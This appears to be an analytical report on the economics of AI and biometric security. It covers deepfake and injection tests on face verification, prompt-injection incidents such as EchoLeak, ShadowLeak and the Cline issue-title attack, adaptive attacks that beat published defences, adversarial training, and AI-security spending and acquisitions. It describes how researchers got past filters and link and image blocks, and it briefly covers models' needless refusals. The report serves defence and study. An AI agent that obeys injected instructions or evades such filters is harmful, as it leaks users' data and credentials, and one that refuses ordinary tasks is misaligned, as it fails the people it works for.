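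Each certificate also covers only part of the problem. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), excludes presentation attacks, so a bank needs evidence from both kinds of test. It does require the laboratory to check that genuine users can get through, which matters because a system that rejected everyone would stop every attack. iProov's sales page, *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*, advertises no successful injections in 40 days of testing, with 1.3 per cent of genuine users rejected. But a bank may use the product for years, and fraudsters may build kits that the laboratory never had.

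Small changes to an attack can matter. In the NIST test, zooming in until the edges of the photo or tablet disappeared raised error rates for every program, sometimes by a lot. NIST could keep its test attacks secret because it was not selling certification. A commercial laboratory tests to published rules for a paying client, so Anderson's warning that vendors shop around for the easiest examiner applies. The points system reduces this risk by giving laboratories a common scale, but each laboratory still decides how hard to look for new attack methods.

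### Who pays for protection

A bank loses money when a fraudster opens an account in a false name and borrows against it, and a government loses money when a fraudster claims a benefit. In both cases the organisation using face verification chooses the defence and bears much of the loss, as mail providers did with spam. Laws against money laundering also require banks to identify their customers, so a bank that does this online cannot simply drop the checks when fraud rises.

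Existing customers are less well protected. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes how a Beijing woman, Li, lost 430,000 yuan ($60,680) in June 2021. A caller posing as a police officer persuaded her to move the money into a new bank account, which scammers emptied through transfers that were supposed to require a face check. Because the loss fell on Li first, the bank shares her reason to want a better check only if a court, a law or the fear of losing customers makes it repay people like her. The same problem arose in the old British disputes over cash machines.

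Rules have also started to drive sales of the tests. An iBeta manager said that a coming European deadline for testing against the specification was "forcing a lot of vendors to look towards it". iBeta expects the international standard due in 2027 to add to demand. The same manager said the industry began to take injected video seriously after a $25 million deepfake fraud in Hong Kong. The tests would not have prevented that fraud, because the fraudsters deceived an employee on a video call and no face-verification software was involved.

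Sellers' statistics are a poor guide to how fast the threat is growing. An iProov executive told SecurityBrief that the company saw an "explosion" in methods of attacking identity checks over 12 months, and ID Tech Wire notes that many sellers report a rise in injection attacks. They may be right, since video-making tools have become cheaper and better. But a seller can count only the attacks it detects, and its count also grows when it wins customers or improves its detector. If a company detects 1,000 attacks in 10 million checks one year and 5,000 in 40 million the next, it can truthfully advertise a 400 per cent rise, although the rate per check rose only 25 per cent. A bank can get a more useful figure by counting how many of the accounts it approved later turned out to be fraudulent.

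## Prompt injection in company assistants and agents

Many companies have connected language models to their email, files and software. An assistant uses these sources to answer questions, while an agent also carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or command line. Prompt injection exploits these connections. Anyone who can put text where the model will read it can try to give it orders.

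### Why models mix up instructions and data

A language model receives one string of text containing the developer's rules, the user's request and the email that the user wants summarised. Developers label each part to show where it came from, but the model has only learned from examples to respect the labels. An attacker can imitate the labels or write an email that sounds like a rule.

Older software had a related weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a database command into a form that expected something like a name. Programmers can block this by checking that each entry has the expected structure. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that such checks don't work for prompt injection, because ordinary language has no fixed structure to check.

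An agent also can't ignore everything it reads. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check the rating of some shoes and buy a different pair if it is below 4.0. The agent has to find the rating on the shop's page and act on it. If the page also contained an instruction to send the customer's address to a stranger, the agent should ignore it. Both pieces of text come from outside and could affect what the agent does next.

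The damage from prompt injection depends on what the model can access and do. A chatbot that only reads web pages can be tricked into giving a wrong answer. If it can also read a mailbox and send information out, an attacker can steal the mail. If it can run commands, an attacker may take over the computer it runs on. Shahriar and colleagues add that tools, memory and autonomy can make a model easier to manipulate, because its safety training does not fully carry over to its work as an agent.

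### Demonstrations by researchers

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that it could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. The email instructed Copilot to put the most sensitive information into the web address of an image. When the employee's program tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker's server.

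The researchers had to get past several defences. Microsoft's filter looked for injected instructions, so they worded the email as an ordinary request to a human reader. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed links in a less common format. The employee's program blocked images from unknown sites, so they routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that it allowed.

Microsoft fixed the weakness, known as EchoLeak, on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public. It found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, so the only known cost was finding and fixing it. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, and customers did not have to do anything to get the fix. A supplier can protect many customers with one piece of work, as large mail providers do with spam filters.

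*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's database of software weaknesses gave it 7.5. It also describes ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's research agent with access to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email made the agent search the inbox and visit a web address that contained what it found. The attack worked every time in repeated tests. Because the request came from the AI service instead of the user's computer, the employer's security records might have shown no trace of it. A company that cannot see such thefts will underestimate its losses and has little basis for setting a security budget.

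Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included the browser agent Claude for Chrome and the memory that agents keep. These successes suggest that researchers can still find weaknesses easily, but they are little evidence of how often criminals exploit those weaknesses.

### Attacks on real users

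In December 2025, Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, set up an agent to sort the problem reports people post on GitHub, where its code is hosted. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and could execute commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, so an attacker could put instructions in a report's title and get the agent to run them.

The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the system that published a new version of the software every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could fill that storage with altered files, wait for the publishing system to load them, and steal the digital keys that Cline used to release software.

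Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's project. Cline did nothing until Khan published the details 39 days later, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. Rizwan (2026) admits in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that staff then cancelled the wrong key and left an exposed one working.

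On 17 February, someone used that key to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to a report with injected instructions in its title. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts downloads at about 4,000 in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the version.

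Rizwan says that the attacker took no user data and that OpenClaw is legitimate software. Even so, the attack may have given thousands of people an agent with full access to their computers without their consent. Cline had to check every release from the previous two months and bring in outside security firms, and its users had to remove the agent. The harm was small mainly because the attacker chose to add something harmless. Khan (2026) warned in *Clinejection* that the weakness could have let someone send malware to millions of developers.

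Cline's users would have borne most of that potential loss, which may help explain why Cline left a free and accurate warning unanswered for more than five weeks. Publicity gave Cline its own reason to fix the weakness.

Other attackers have used prompt injection to steal credentials. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE, in which attackers published at least 19 software packages with names resembling those of legitimate tools. The packages fed hidden instructions to developers' AI assistants, which then collected login keys and cloud passwords and sent them to the attackers. Sophos, a security company, considers attacks on AI development tools an immediate danger but says most other AI-related threats are still emerging or confined to demonstrations.

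### What an attacker can gain

The right to publish software can be worth far more to an attacker than stolen mail or passwords, because a malicious release can reach everyone who installs the next version. In the Cline case, one title posted on a public website led to about 4,000 downloads of an unauthorized release. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned web page and 1 per cent obey it, the attacker gains 100 victims from text that costs almost nothing to post.

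So far, few people seem to be using prompt injection well. Google searched a public web archive for known kinds of prompt injection. The archive collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Many of the matches were harmless, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the examples looked like pranks or experiments. Some were instructions to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

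The search did not cover social media, and a search for known attacks would probably miss an email as carefully worded as the one in EchoLeak. Criminals are also becoming more interested in prompt injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing tools to target AI agents.

Criminals often have easier ways than prompt injection to reach company data. Sophos cites an IBM estimate that more than 300,000 ChatGPT logins appeared for sale in 2025. It also describes a 2026 break-in at the software company Vercel, where an employee had given an outside AI tool, Context.ai, full access to a company Google account. Attackers broke into Context.ai and used that access to enter Vercel's systems, apparently without prompt injection.

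### Defences against an attacker who adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones.

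Nasr and colleagues tested defences with adaptive attackers. In one method, a language model proposes many versions of an attack, the researchers try them on the defended system, and the model refines the ones that came closest to working. Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

| Type of defence | Example | Attacks that succeeded in the adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's request after the outside text | Prompt Sandwiching | More than 95% |
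| Train the model on examples of attacks | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Filter the text with a separate model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Run the agent again with a different request and compare its actions | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

On a standard list of attacks, Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2 per cent success rate.

The filters failed partly because the successful attacks looked like normal office messages. One attack claimed that company policy required the assistant to delete a temporary file whenever it moved a calendar appointment. A filter strict enough to stop such a message would also stop many genuine ones.

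The researchers also held a public contest with more than 500 participants, who found hundreds of successful attacks. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while for each task at least one contestant succeeded. A company that tests its assistant only with software can therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

These results may overstate the danger from an ordinary criminal. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be beaten at all, and they gave the attacker as much computing as it needed. Their attacks on filters also used the filter's confidence about each attempt, which a criminal may not be able to see. They still recommend filters as a limited part of a wider defence, because filters are easy to add and stop some crude attacks, which probably include many of those that Google found.

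Filters and similar defences can also stop an agent from doing its job. Chen and colleagues compare several that Nasr and colleagues had tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. Without a defence, the agent completed 74.2 per cent of ordinary tasks. With Model Armor, Google's own filter, it completed 58.8 per cent, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 90 per cent of the time. With MELON, which uses extra tokens and time because it runs the agent twice, it completed 57.7 per cent. If each completed task is worth $1, Model Armor costs the company $154 per 1,000 tasks, so it has to prevent more than that in losses to be worth using.

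### Training that makes attacks more expensive

SecPO, an adversarial training method that Chen and colleagues released in autumn 2026, trains a model to ignore injected instructions. For each training example, another language model tries up to 240 wordings of an attack against the current version of the model, and the most effective one goes into the training data.

SecPO also corrects a flaw in the way Meta-SecAlign keeps a model useful during training. Meta-SecAlign penalises the model for behaving very differently from the undefended version on the same input. When that input contains an attack, the undefended version obeys the attacker, so the penalty pushes the new model towards obeying too. SecPO instead compares the new model with the undefended version's behaviour when the attack is absent. In tests on a small model, one adaptive attack succeeded 89.1 per cent of the time against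 Meta-SecAlign. Training on stronger attacks lowered this to 29.2 per cent, and adding the new comparison lowered it to 12.3 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then defended a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and attacked it on 80 office and travel tasks, with up to 800 attempts per task.

| Model | Tasks on which an attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Average attempts per success | Average cost per success |
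|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 81.3% | 89.7% | 26 | $0.88 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 87.6% | 109 | $5.92 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 8.8% | 90.7% | 227 | $34.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 93.8% | 164 | $8.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 95.9% | 70 | $2.68 |

SecPO raised the average cost of a successful attack almost sixfold compared with Meta-SecAlign, without reducing the model's usefulness on these tasks. The 8.8 per cent represents only seven successful attacks, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 3.6 and 17.2 per cent. The test therefore cannot show whether SecPO is safer than GPT-5.5, a much larger OpenAI model with several defences.

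This kind of protection is fairly cheap to reproduce. Creating the attacks while training the small model took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips. Reusing those attacks to defend the larger model took 7 hours on eight chips, or about $170 at $3 per chip-hour. Chen and colleagues give away the models and training data, so any company that runs its own model can use them.

### What the higher cost deters

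The $34.90 average covers only successful attacks, so it leaves out the money spent on failures. With SecPO, the attacker failed on 73 of the 80 tasks after using up to 800 attempts on each. If every attempt costs about the same, the attacks cost roughly $9,200 in total, or $1,300 per success. The same calculation gives about $18 per success for Meta-SecAlign and $7 for the undefended model, so a success against SecPO costs more than 70 times as much as one against Meta-SecAlign.

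An attacker could spend less by giving up early. Half of the successful attacks on SecPO took 96 attempts or fewer, so an attacker who stopped after 96 attempts on every task would succeed on about four of the 80 and pay just under $300 for each success.

The cost also depends on the price of the models that write and judge the attacks. Chen and colleagues used an expensive setup for the table, but they released a cheaper one that can run the full search on all 80 tasks for less than $200. If this setup succeeded against SecPO as often as the expensive one, each success would cost under $30. They found that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused to help write attacks, while several cheap Chinese models agreed, so an attacker can probably use the cheaper setup.

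A cost of even $30 should deter criminals who expect to make a few dollars from breaking into one ordinary mailbox. It would not deter a thief seeking a key that allows them to publish software to thousands of people. An attacker may also be able to reuse a successful text. If an attack costs $1,300 to develop and works on 200 people who visit the same page, it costs $6.50 per victim.

The test does not show how often such reuse would work, because each attack was written for one task. The attacker in the test also knew the user's request and the text the agent would read, which a real attacker usually would not. But a criminal can often buy access to the same assistant and practise on it without alerting the victim.

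The attacks that still worked against SecPO usually presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. In a separate test, 140 of 1,838 attacks succeeded. In 75 of those, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have little reason to suspect an attack.

A model can also become safer by refusing too much. In the same test, 2.2 per cent of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5.0, compared with 7.6 per cent for SecPO and 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. But Opus 5.0 completed 58.2 per cent of the users' tasks, while SecPO completed 74.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 71.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that needless refusals also limited Opus 5.0's performance in a test without attacks. A company that compares only attack success rates may choose an agent that completes fewer tasks.

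### Limiting what an agent may do

A company can also limit the harm a model can do when an attack fools it. EchoLeak worked because Copilot could read an outsider's email, read internal files and cause a request to an outside server. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the theft. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from internal documents and giving the assistant only the access it needs. Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, although an assistant that ignores those messages may miss relevant information.

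Cline chose this approach after its own incident. It removed the agent that sorted reports and said any replacement would have read-only access and could not run commands. It also stopped using shared storage in the systems that handle its publishing keys. Cline paid outside firms to review its systems, but its list of changes does not include a guardrail that filters text.

Suppose a company's assistant has a 20 per cent chance each year of being compromised by an attack that would cost $500,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a guardrail that halves the chance is worth up to $50,000 a year. If tighter permissions cut the damage to $25,000, the expected loss falls to $5,000 and the same guardrail is worth at most $2,500. Tighter permissions are therefore a substitute for guardrails, as in Choi's model. They pay for themselves if they cost less than $95,000 a year in setup and lost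 work.

Permission limits also help when attackers steal an account instead of fooling the model. If Vercel's employee had given Context.ai access to only one folder, the attackers would probably have gained much less. A filter on the tool's text would have made no difference.

Such limits are hard to get right. Cline's agent had only limited access to the company's GitHub project, but attackers could get round this restriction through the shared storage. Chen and colleagues also cite recent escapes from sandboxes (closed environments for running programs safely) and recommend combining several layers of defence.

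Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't prevent harm from bad advice. In one test, an injected instruction told an agent that was diagnosing a patient to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The agent with Meta-SecAlign did so, while the one with SecPO gave the correct diagnosis. A hospital would therefore have more reason to pay for a robust model than a company whose main worry is stolen files.

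### What companies do in practice

Companies appear to have connected agents to important systems faster than they have learned to control them. A 2026 survey by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, which sells access controls, found that 71 per cent of large companies had agents with access to core business systems, but only 16 per cent governed that access effectively, according to Sophos. More than three-quarters of the companies with such agents therefore lacked effective control. In the same survey, 95 per cent of respondents doubted that they could detect or contain misuse of AI.

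Sophos cites a finding by Pentera, which sells security testing, that only 1 per cent of companies have a dedicated AI security budget. The others may pay for protection from their general security budgets, so the figure reflects how companies organise their spending more than how much they spend. Total spending is hard to measure because a company without a separate budget may not know what it spends on AI security.

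BeyondTrust, another seller of access controls, reported that the number of active agents within companies grew by 466.7 per cent in a year. Spending on protection would have had to grow almost sixfold to stay the same per agent. The increase probably started from a small base, and BeyondTrust has a commercial reason to publicise it.

It is less clear whether companies with more agents buy more protection. Splunk, which sells security monitoring, surveyed security chiefs and found that those at companies with more AI experience worried more about risks such as data leaks, according to Sophos. In a McKinsey survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents said security concerns were the main barrier to expanding the use of agents. Companies may therefore respond to the risk by using fewer agents, as Choi's model predicts when losses are severe. Neither survey result measures what companies spend.

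Companies that pay for testing may not act on the results. Cobalt, which sells security tests, found serious weaknesses in AI applications at 2.7 times the rate in traditional software, and companies resolved only 38 per cent of the issues during testing. Part of the problem may be that no one is clearly responsible. In McKinsey's survey, organisations that had explicitly put someone in charge of responsible AI averaged 2.6 for the maturity of their controls, compared with 1.8 for those that had not. The difference could also arise because organisations that already take the risks seriously are more likely to put someone in charge.

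## Spending on AI security and the purchase of start-ups, 2024 to 2026

Few companies keep a separate budget for AI security, so estimates of total spending come mainly from market researchers. Gartner (2026), which sells research to both buyers and sellers of technology, puts company spending on "securing AI" at $2.8 billion in 2026. It expects almost $4.8 billion in 2027, a rise of 68.7 per cent, and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Its growth rates imply about $1.5 billion in 2025.

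Companies spend far more on other kinds of security than on securing AI. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* (2026), an analysis of Gartner's paid data, puts all spending on information security at $247.5 billion in 2026. Spending on securing AI is a little over 1 per cent of that. On the same data, it is forecast to reach $16 billion by 2030, or about 4 per cent of that year's total.

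### What the forecast counts

Gartner's category covers tools that protect AI models, AI applications and employees' use of AI (Tarre, 2026, *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*). It excludes security products that use AI to detect ordinary attacks. Gartner describes four main areas, but the largest accounts for only $851 million in 2027, and the four together make up just over half of the total. The rest is in a fifth row of Gartner's table.

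| Segment | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 ($ million) | Share of 2027 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 | 18% |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | 16% |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | 10% |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | 9% |
| Other securing AI | 1,368 | 2,292 | 48% |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 | 100% |

Gartner does not define "Other securing AI", which makes up almost half of the best-known estimate of this market. The category may include tools that manage the identities and permissions of AI agents, or that protect training data, since none of the four named categories clearly covers those.

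Only some of the remaining spending pays for resistance to adversarial attacks. AI application security comes closest, since it should include guardrails and automated tests. Usage control mostly monitors which AI services employees use and what data they enter. Governance platforms track a company's AI systems and check them against its rules. Gateways manage the traffic between a company's programs and the models they call, and some also filter it.

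If "Other" includes no protection against attacks, companies will spend about $508 million on such protection in 2026. If "Other" is split in the same proportions as the named segments, the figure is about $980 million, rising to $1.6 billion in 2027. Counting all of "Other" and all gateways gives $2.1 billion for 2026. A billion dollars is a reasonable guess for 2026, but the true figure could easily be half or double that.

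Gartner counts securing AI as security software, so its forecast, the highest of these figures, probably excludes spending on consultants and hired red teams. Across the whole security market, companies spend about 74 cents on services for every dollar they spend on software. If that ratio held for AI, services would add about $2.1 billion in 2026. The forecast also leaves out free software and developers' own tools.

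Other forecasters define the market differently. BriefGlance's *AI Security Market to Hit $8B, Igniting New Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a weak source, reports a forecast of nearly $8 billion for "AI systems security" in 2030, about half of Gartner's figure for that year.

### AI that defends ordinary software

In 2026, companies also spent far more on AI that defends ordinary software, and forecasts of that spending are often labeled "AI security" too. Gartner calls this category AI-amplified security, meaning existing security products with AI built in.

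| What the figure covers | 2026 ($ billion) | 2030 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Securing AI | 2.8 | 16 |
| "Other security software", the category that contains securing AI | 18.3 | 37.5 |
| AI-amplified security | 49 | 204 |
| All information security | 247.5 | 372.8 |

Companies spend about 17 times as much on security products that use AI as on products that secure AI. Spending on products that use AI is a poor measure of demand for adversarial robustness, because a company can buy an AI tool that detects intruders without using AI for anything else.

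Much of the larger number is also existing spending that has been reclassified. Software Strategies Blog (2026) points out that AI-amplified security is part of the security budget, not an addition to it. When a firm's antivirus supplier adds an AI assistant to its product, the spending can move into the AI-amplified category even if the bill stays the same. Spending on products without AI is forecast to fall from $182.9 billion in 2024 to $168.4 billion in 2030, while the total market nearly doubles. The blog warns that this comparison combines two forecasts that Gartner built separately.

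The second row of the table can be misread in a different way. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $248.9B security forecast makes securing AI the only segment accelerating* (2026) calls the whole category "the securing AI segment" and says that by 2029 it will be the largest item in company security budgets, at $31.2 billion. The blog's later analysis puts securing AI at only about 16 per cent of the category in 2026 and 43 per cent in 2030, so a reader who took the label literally would overestimate the 2026 market more than sixfold.

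### Whether protection keeps pace with AI

Gartner's forecasts allow a rough estimate of the elasticity of AI security spending with respect to AI use. Using figures that Gartner (2026) published in May, the table compares growth in several kinds of AI spending with growth in spending on securing AI, which is 83.0 per cent in 2026 and 68.7 per cent in 2027.

| AI spending used for comparison | Growth in 2026 | Ratio in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Ratio in 2027 |
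|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI spending | 47.1% | 1.8 | 34.6% | 2.0 |
| AI infrastructure | 46.7% | 1.8 | 32.1% | 2.1 |
| AI software | 60.2% | 1.4 | 40.9% | 1.7 |
| AI models | 110.4% | 0.8 | 81.5% | 0.8 |

Spending on AI security seems to grow almost twice as fast as total AI spending, but it grows more slowly than spending on models. For every $100 that customers spend on models, they spend about $10 on securing AI in 2025 and $8.10 in 2027. For every $100 they spend on AI software, security spending rises from 55 cents to 75 cents.

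Total AI spending is probably the worst of these comparisons. Infrastructure makes up 55 per cent of it in 2026, and most of the buyers so far have been technology companies building data centres. A new data centre creates no need for a guardrail until someone runs an application in it. Spending on models tracks use more closely, but price changes distort it. If the price of a given amount of use halved in 2026 while spending on models rose 110 per cent, use would have risen by about 320 per cent, and the ratio would be about 0.3.

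Gartner also revises the comparison figures often. Within about three months of its April forecast, it raised projected AI infrastructure spending for 2025 to 2030 by $500.8 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog. It cut its forecast for generative models over the same period by $57.8 billion, but raised their projected growth in 2026 from 110 to 117 per cent. Customers were running more applications on cheaper models.

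Gartner first counted securing AI as a category in its June 2026 security forecast. Until then it had expected growth in "other security software" to slow from 7.3 per cent in 2026 to 3.6 per cent in 2030. Once it included securing AI, it expected growth to rise from 16.3 to 20.1 per cent over the same period. The new category added $20.3 billion to the 2030 forecast, while the forecast for the rest of the market fell slightly. Most of the apparent surge in demand between the two forecasts therefore came from a change in what Gartner counted.

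Even stable forecasts would be weak evidence of elasticity. Analysts presumably base their predictions of spending on AI protection partly on predictions of AI use, so the ratio may mainly reflect their assumption about how the two are related. An estimate from real purchases would need data on companies that expanded their use of AI for different reasons, since in Choi's model the elasticity depends on why use grew. It would also have to separate the effect of AI use from the effects of new laws and publicised attacks, which raised spending in the same years. The forecasts are compatible with an elasticity above 1, which Gordon and Loeb's simpler formula predicts for a young market, but they do not establish it.

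### What the buyers of start-ups paid

Established security firms have been buying AI security start-ups since 2024. In *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, the research firm Forrester counted eight purchases in 18 months and put the total at more than $2 billion, based partly on estimated prices.

Two buyers reported lower prices than Forrester did in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Forrester put the price of Prompt Security at about $250 million, but SentinelOne's *Form 8-K* (2025) gives about $180 million in cash and shares. Forrester put Pangea at $260 million, but CrowdStrike's *Form 10-Q* (2025) records $222.7 million after subtracting the cash Pangea held. The table uses the filings for these two deals and Forrester's figures for the other deals of $1 million or more that it lists.

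| Start-up | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | About $500 million (estimate) |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | $300 million to $350 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | $222.7 million (filing) |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | About $180 million (filing) |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million |
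| Apex Security | Tenable | About $105 million |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Not disclosed |

SentinelOne's *Form 10-K* (2026) gives a third figure for Prompt Security, $160.2 million. Part of the difference is probably that accounting rules treat payments that depend on staff staying as wages, not as part of the purchase price. The report values the 1.56 million shares in the deal at about $11 each, although the stock had closed at $18.34 five weeks before the sale went through. SentinelOne also recorded a $30 million tax cost for fitting Prompt's intellectual property into its own structure. The whole purchase cost it about $210 million, still well below Forrester's figure.

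Security firms paid roughly $2.4 billion in the eight deals with known prices. That is almost five times the amount customers spent in 2025 on AI application security and AI usage control (about $510 million), the two segments where Gartner sees a wave of start-ups. The eight companies are only some of those competing in these segments, so the prices reflect expected demand much more than current sales.

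A company that buys another has to split the price between the assets it can value separately, such as technology and customer relationships, and record the rest as goodwill. When SentinelOne bought Prompt, it valued the technology at $20 million and the customer relationships at $1.6 million, and recorded $131.3 million of goodwill. When CrowdStrike bought Pangea, it valued the technology at $13.2 million, listed no separate value for customers, and recorded $210.2 million of goodwill. Both buyers attributed the goodwill mainly to the start-up's workforce and the benefits of combining the businesses, and CrowdStrike also cited growth in new markets.

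High goodwill is normal when a large software firm buys a young one. SentinelOne bought Observo, which handles security data, in the same month as Prompt, and 82 per cent of Observo's price was goodwill too. But SentinelOne expects Observo's technology to be useful for five years and Prompt's for two. A two-year life fits a product that has to keep up with new attacks, as spam filters did. CrowdStrike estimated a useful life of six years for Pangea's technology, so the buyers did not agree on how quickly such products become obsolete.

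Forrester thinks the buyers wanted talent and a quicker route to market, and above all to avoid being "the only major player without an AI security story". Firms with that motive may buy start-ups even when few customers are asking for the product. Start-ups also had reasons to sell, because security chiefs' budgets were under pressure and small companies struggle to meet every country's rules on where data and suppliers must be located.

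The list is incomplete. Zeltser, a security specialist, and Sounil Yu maintain a catalogue of products that defend AI systems. Zeltser reports that it contains 239 products and that other companies have already acquired the makers of more than one in ten.

Some start-ups have stayed independent and can still raise money. HiddenLayer, which protects and tests AI models, raised $100 million in September 2026, about a fifth of what Gartner expects customers to spend on AI application security that year. But investors have put less money into the field than the publicity suggests. Zeltser cites an analysis by Mike Privette, which found that AI security, including products that use AI for defence, made up 9 per cent of cybersecurity funding deals over three years but only 3 per cent of the money. The average AI security deal was therefore about a third the size of the average cybersecurity deal.

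### Bundles, free tools and trusted names

Most of the acquired products are becoming features of larger ones. Forrester tells security chiefs to expect the firewalls and monitoring systems they already use to include tools that scan models, filter prompts and restrict agents, and advises them to ask whether suppliers will charge separately for these tools.

Buyers may choose a bundled security product over a better one that costs extra. Suppose a company's existing supplier adds a guardrail at no charge, and it prevents $60,000 of expected losses a year. An independent firm sells one for $80,000 that prevents $120,000. Without the bundle, the company would buy the independent product and gain $40,000. With the bundle, the independent product would prevent only $60,000 more in losses, which is less than its price, so the company would not buy it. A buyer who can't tell which product is better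 would have no reason to pay more for the independent one.

Bundles also save buyers from seeking approval for a new contract. An analyst quoted by Gartner (2025) said that established security spending would continue as normal, but that some organisations were being more cautious about anything new.

Bundling can leave customers better protected overall, because a supplier that includes a guardrail in thousands of contracts also protects small firms that would never have bought their own. Spending on the guardrail then no longer appears in the statistics, as happened with spam filters.

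Gartner expects large suppliers to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, which build on systems that companies already own, and start-ups to compete harder in application security and usage control. Zeltser finds a similar division. Suppliers that already checked code for flaws now check code written by AI, and those that protected data now protect training data. Start-ups have done better with problems that have no close equivalent in older software, such as securing prompts and the tools that agents use.

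Almost half of the products in Zeltser's catalogue are marketed as protecting the data that flows through an AI system while it runs, such as prompts, retrieved documents and an agent's memory. Only nine help a company respond to an attack, and two help it recover. Majumdar and Chavan's model suggests that faster repair is sometimes the best use of extra money, so companies may be buying too many of the products that are easy to sell. Zeltser argues that there are few response and recovery products because this work depends on people, while software can do more of the blocking and detecting. A company could therefore spend heavily on responding to attacks without buying any product from the catalogue.

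Free software holds down the price of testing. NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and a free tool from Promptfoo all attack an AI system automatically and record which attacks work. NVIDIA sells AI chips and Microsoft sells AI services, so both can gain from giving away tools that make customers more confident about deploying AI. A firm that charges for automated tests has to offer something more, such as new attacks, skilled people or reports that an auditor will accept.

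These tools could also make quality easier to judge, because a buyer could run the same attacks against three guardrails before choosing one. The buyer would still have to pay engineers to run the tests, and the results may be misleading. Sellers can run the free attacks too and adjust their products to block them, so a high score may not carry over to new attacks, as in Young's test. Adding attacks that no seller has seen gives a better comparison.

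Buyers who can't judge quality tend to rely on a company's name. A large supplier has more to lose from a failure, and it can offer a guarantee. CrowdStrike gives some customers a limited warranty that covers certain costs after a breach, and SentinelOne has a similar scheme. These warranties are weak evidence of how well a product stops attacks on AI, because both are limited and conditional, and both companies have insured against some of the cost. Neither company had incurred material costs from them, which could mean that the products work or that few customers qualify for payment.

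Reputation may also be a weak check. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers around the world. More than a year later, the company still warned investors that the incident was hurting sales and customer relationships, but its subscription revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was 21 per cent higher than a year before. Customers had all seen that failure, but they would be much less likely to notice a guardrail that let through a carefully written prompt injection.

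### When a model developer sells the protection

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software companies use to test applications built on many developers' models. A company choosing between OpenAI and a rival may now compare them with a tool that OpenAI owns.

The owner of a test could favour its own model through its choice of attacks, without reporting anything false. Suppose model A blocks 95 per cent of role-playing jailbreaks and 80 per cent of hidden instructions, and model B does the reverse. If the test is 80 per cent role-playing jailbreaks and 20 per cent hidden instructions, A scores 92 per cent and B scores 83. With the proportions reversed, B scores 92 and A scores 83. Neither mixture is obviously wrong. A testing company may also learn about weaknesses in its customers' systems and in rival models before anyone has fixed them.

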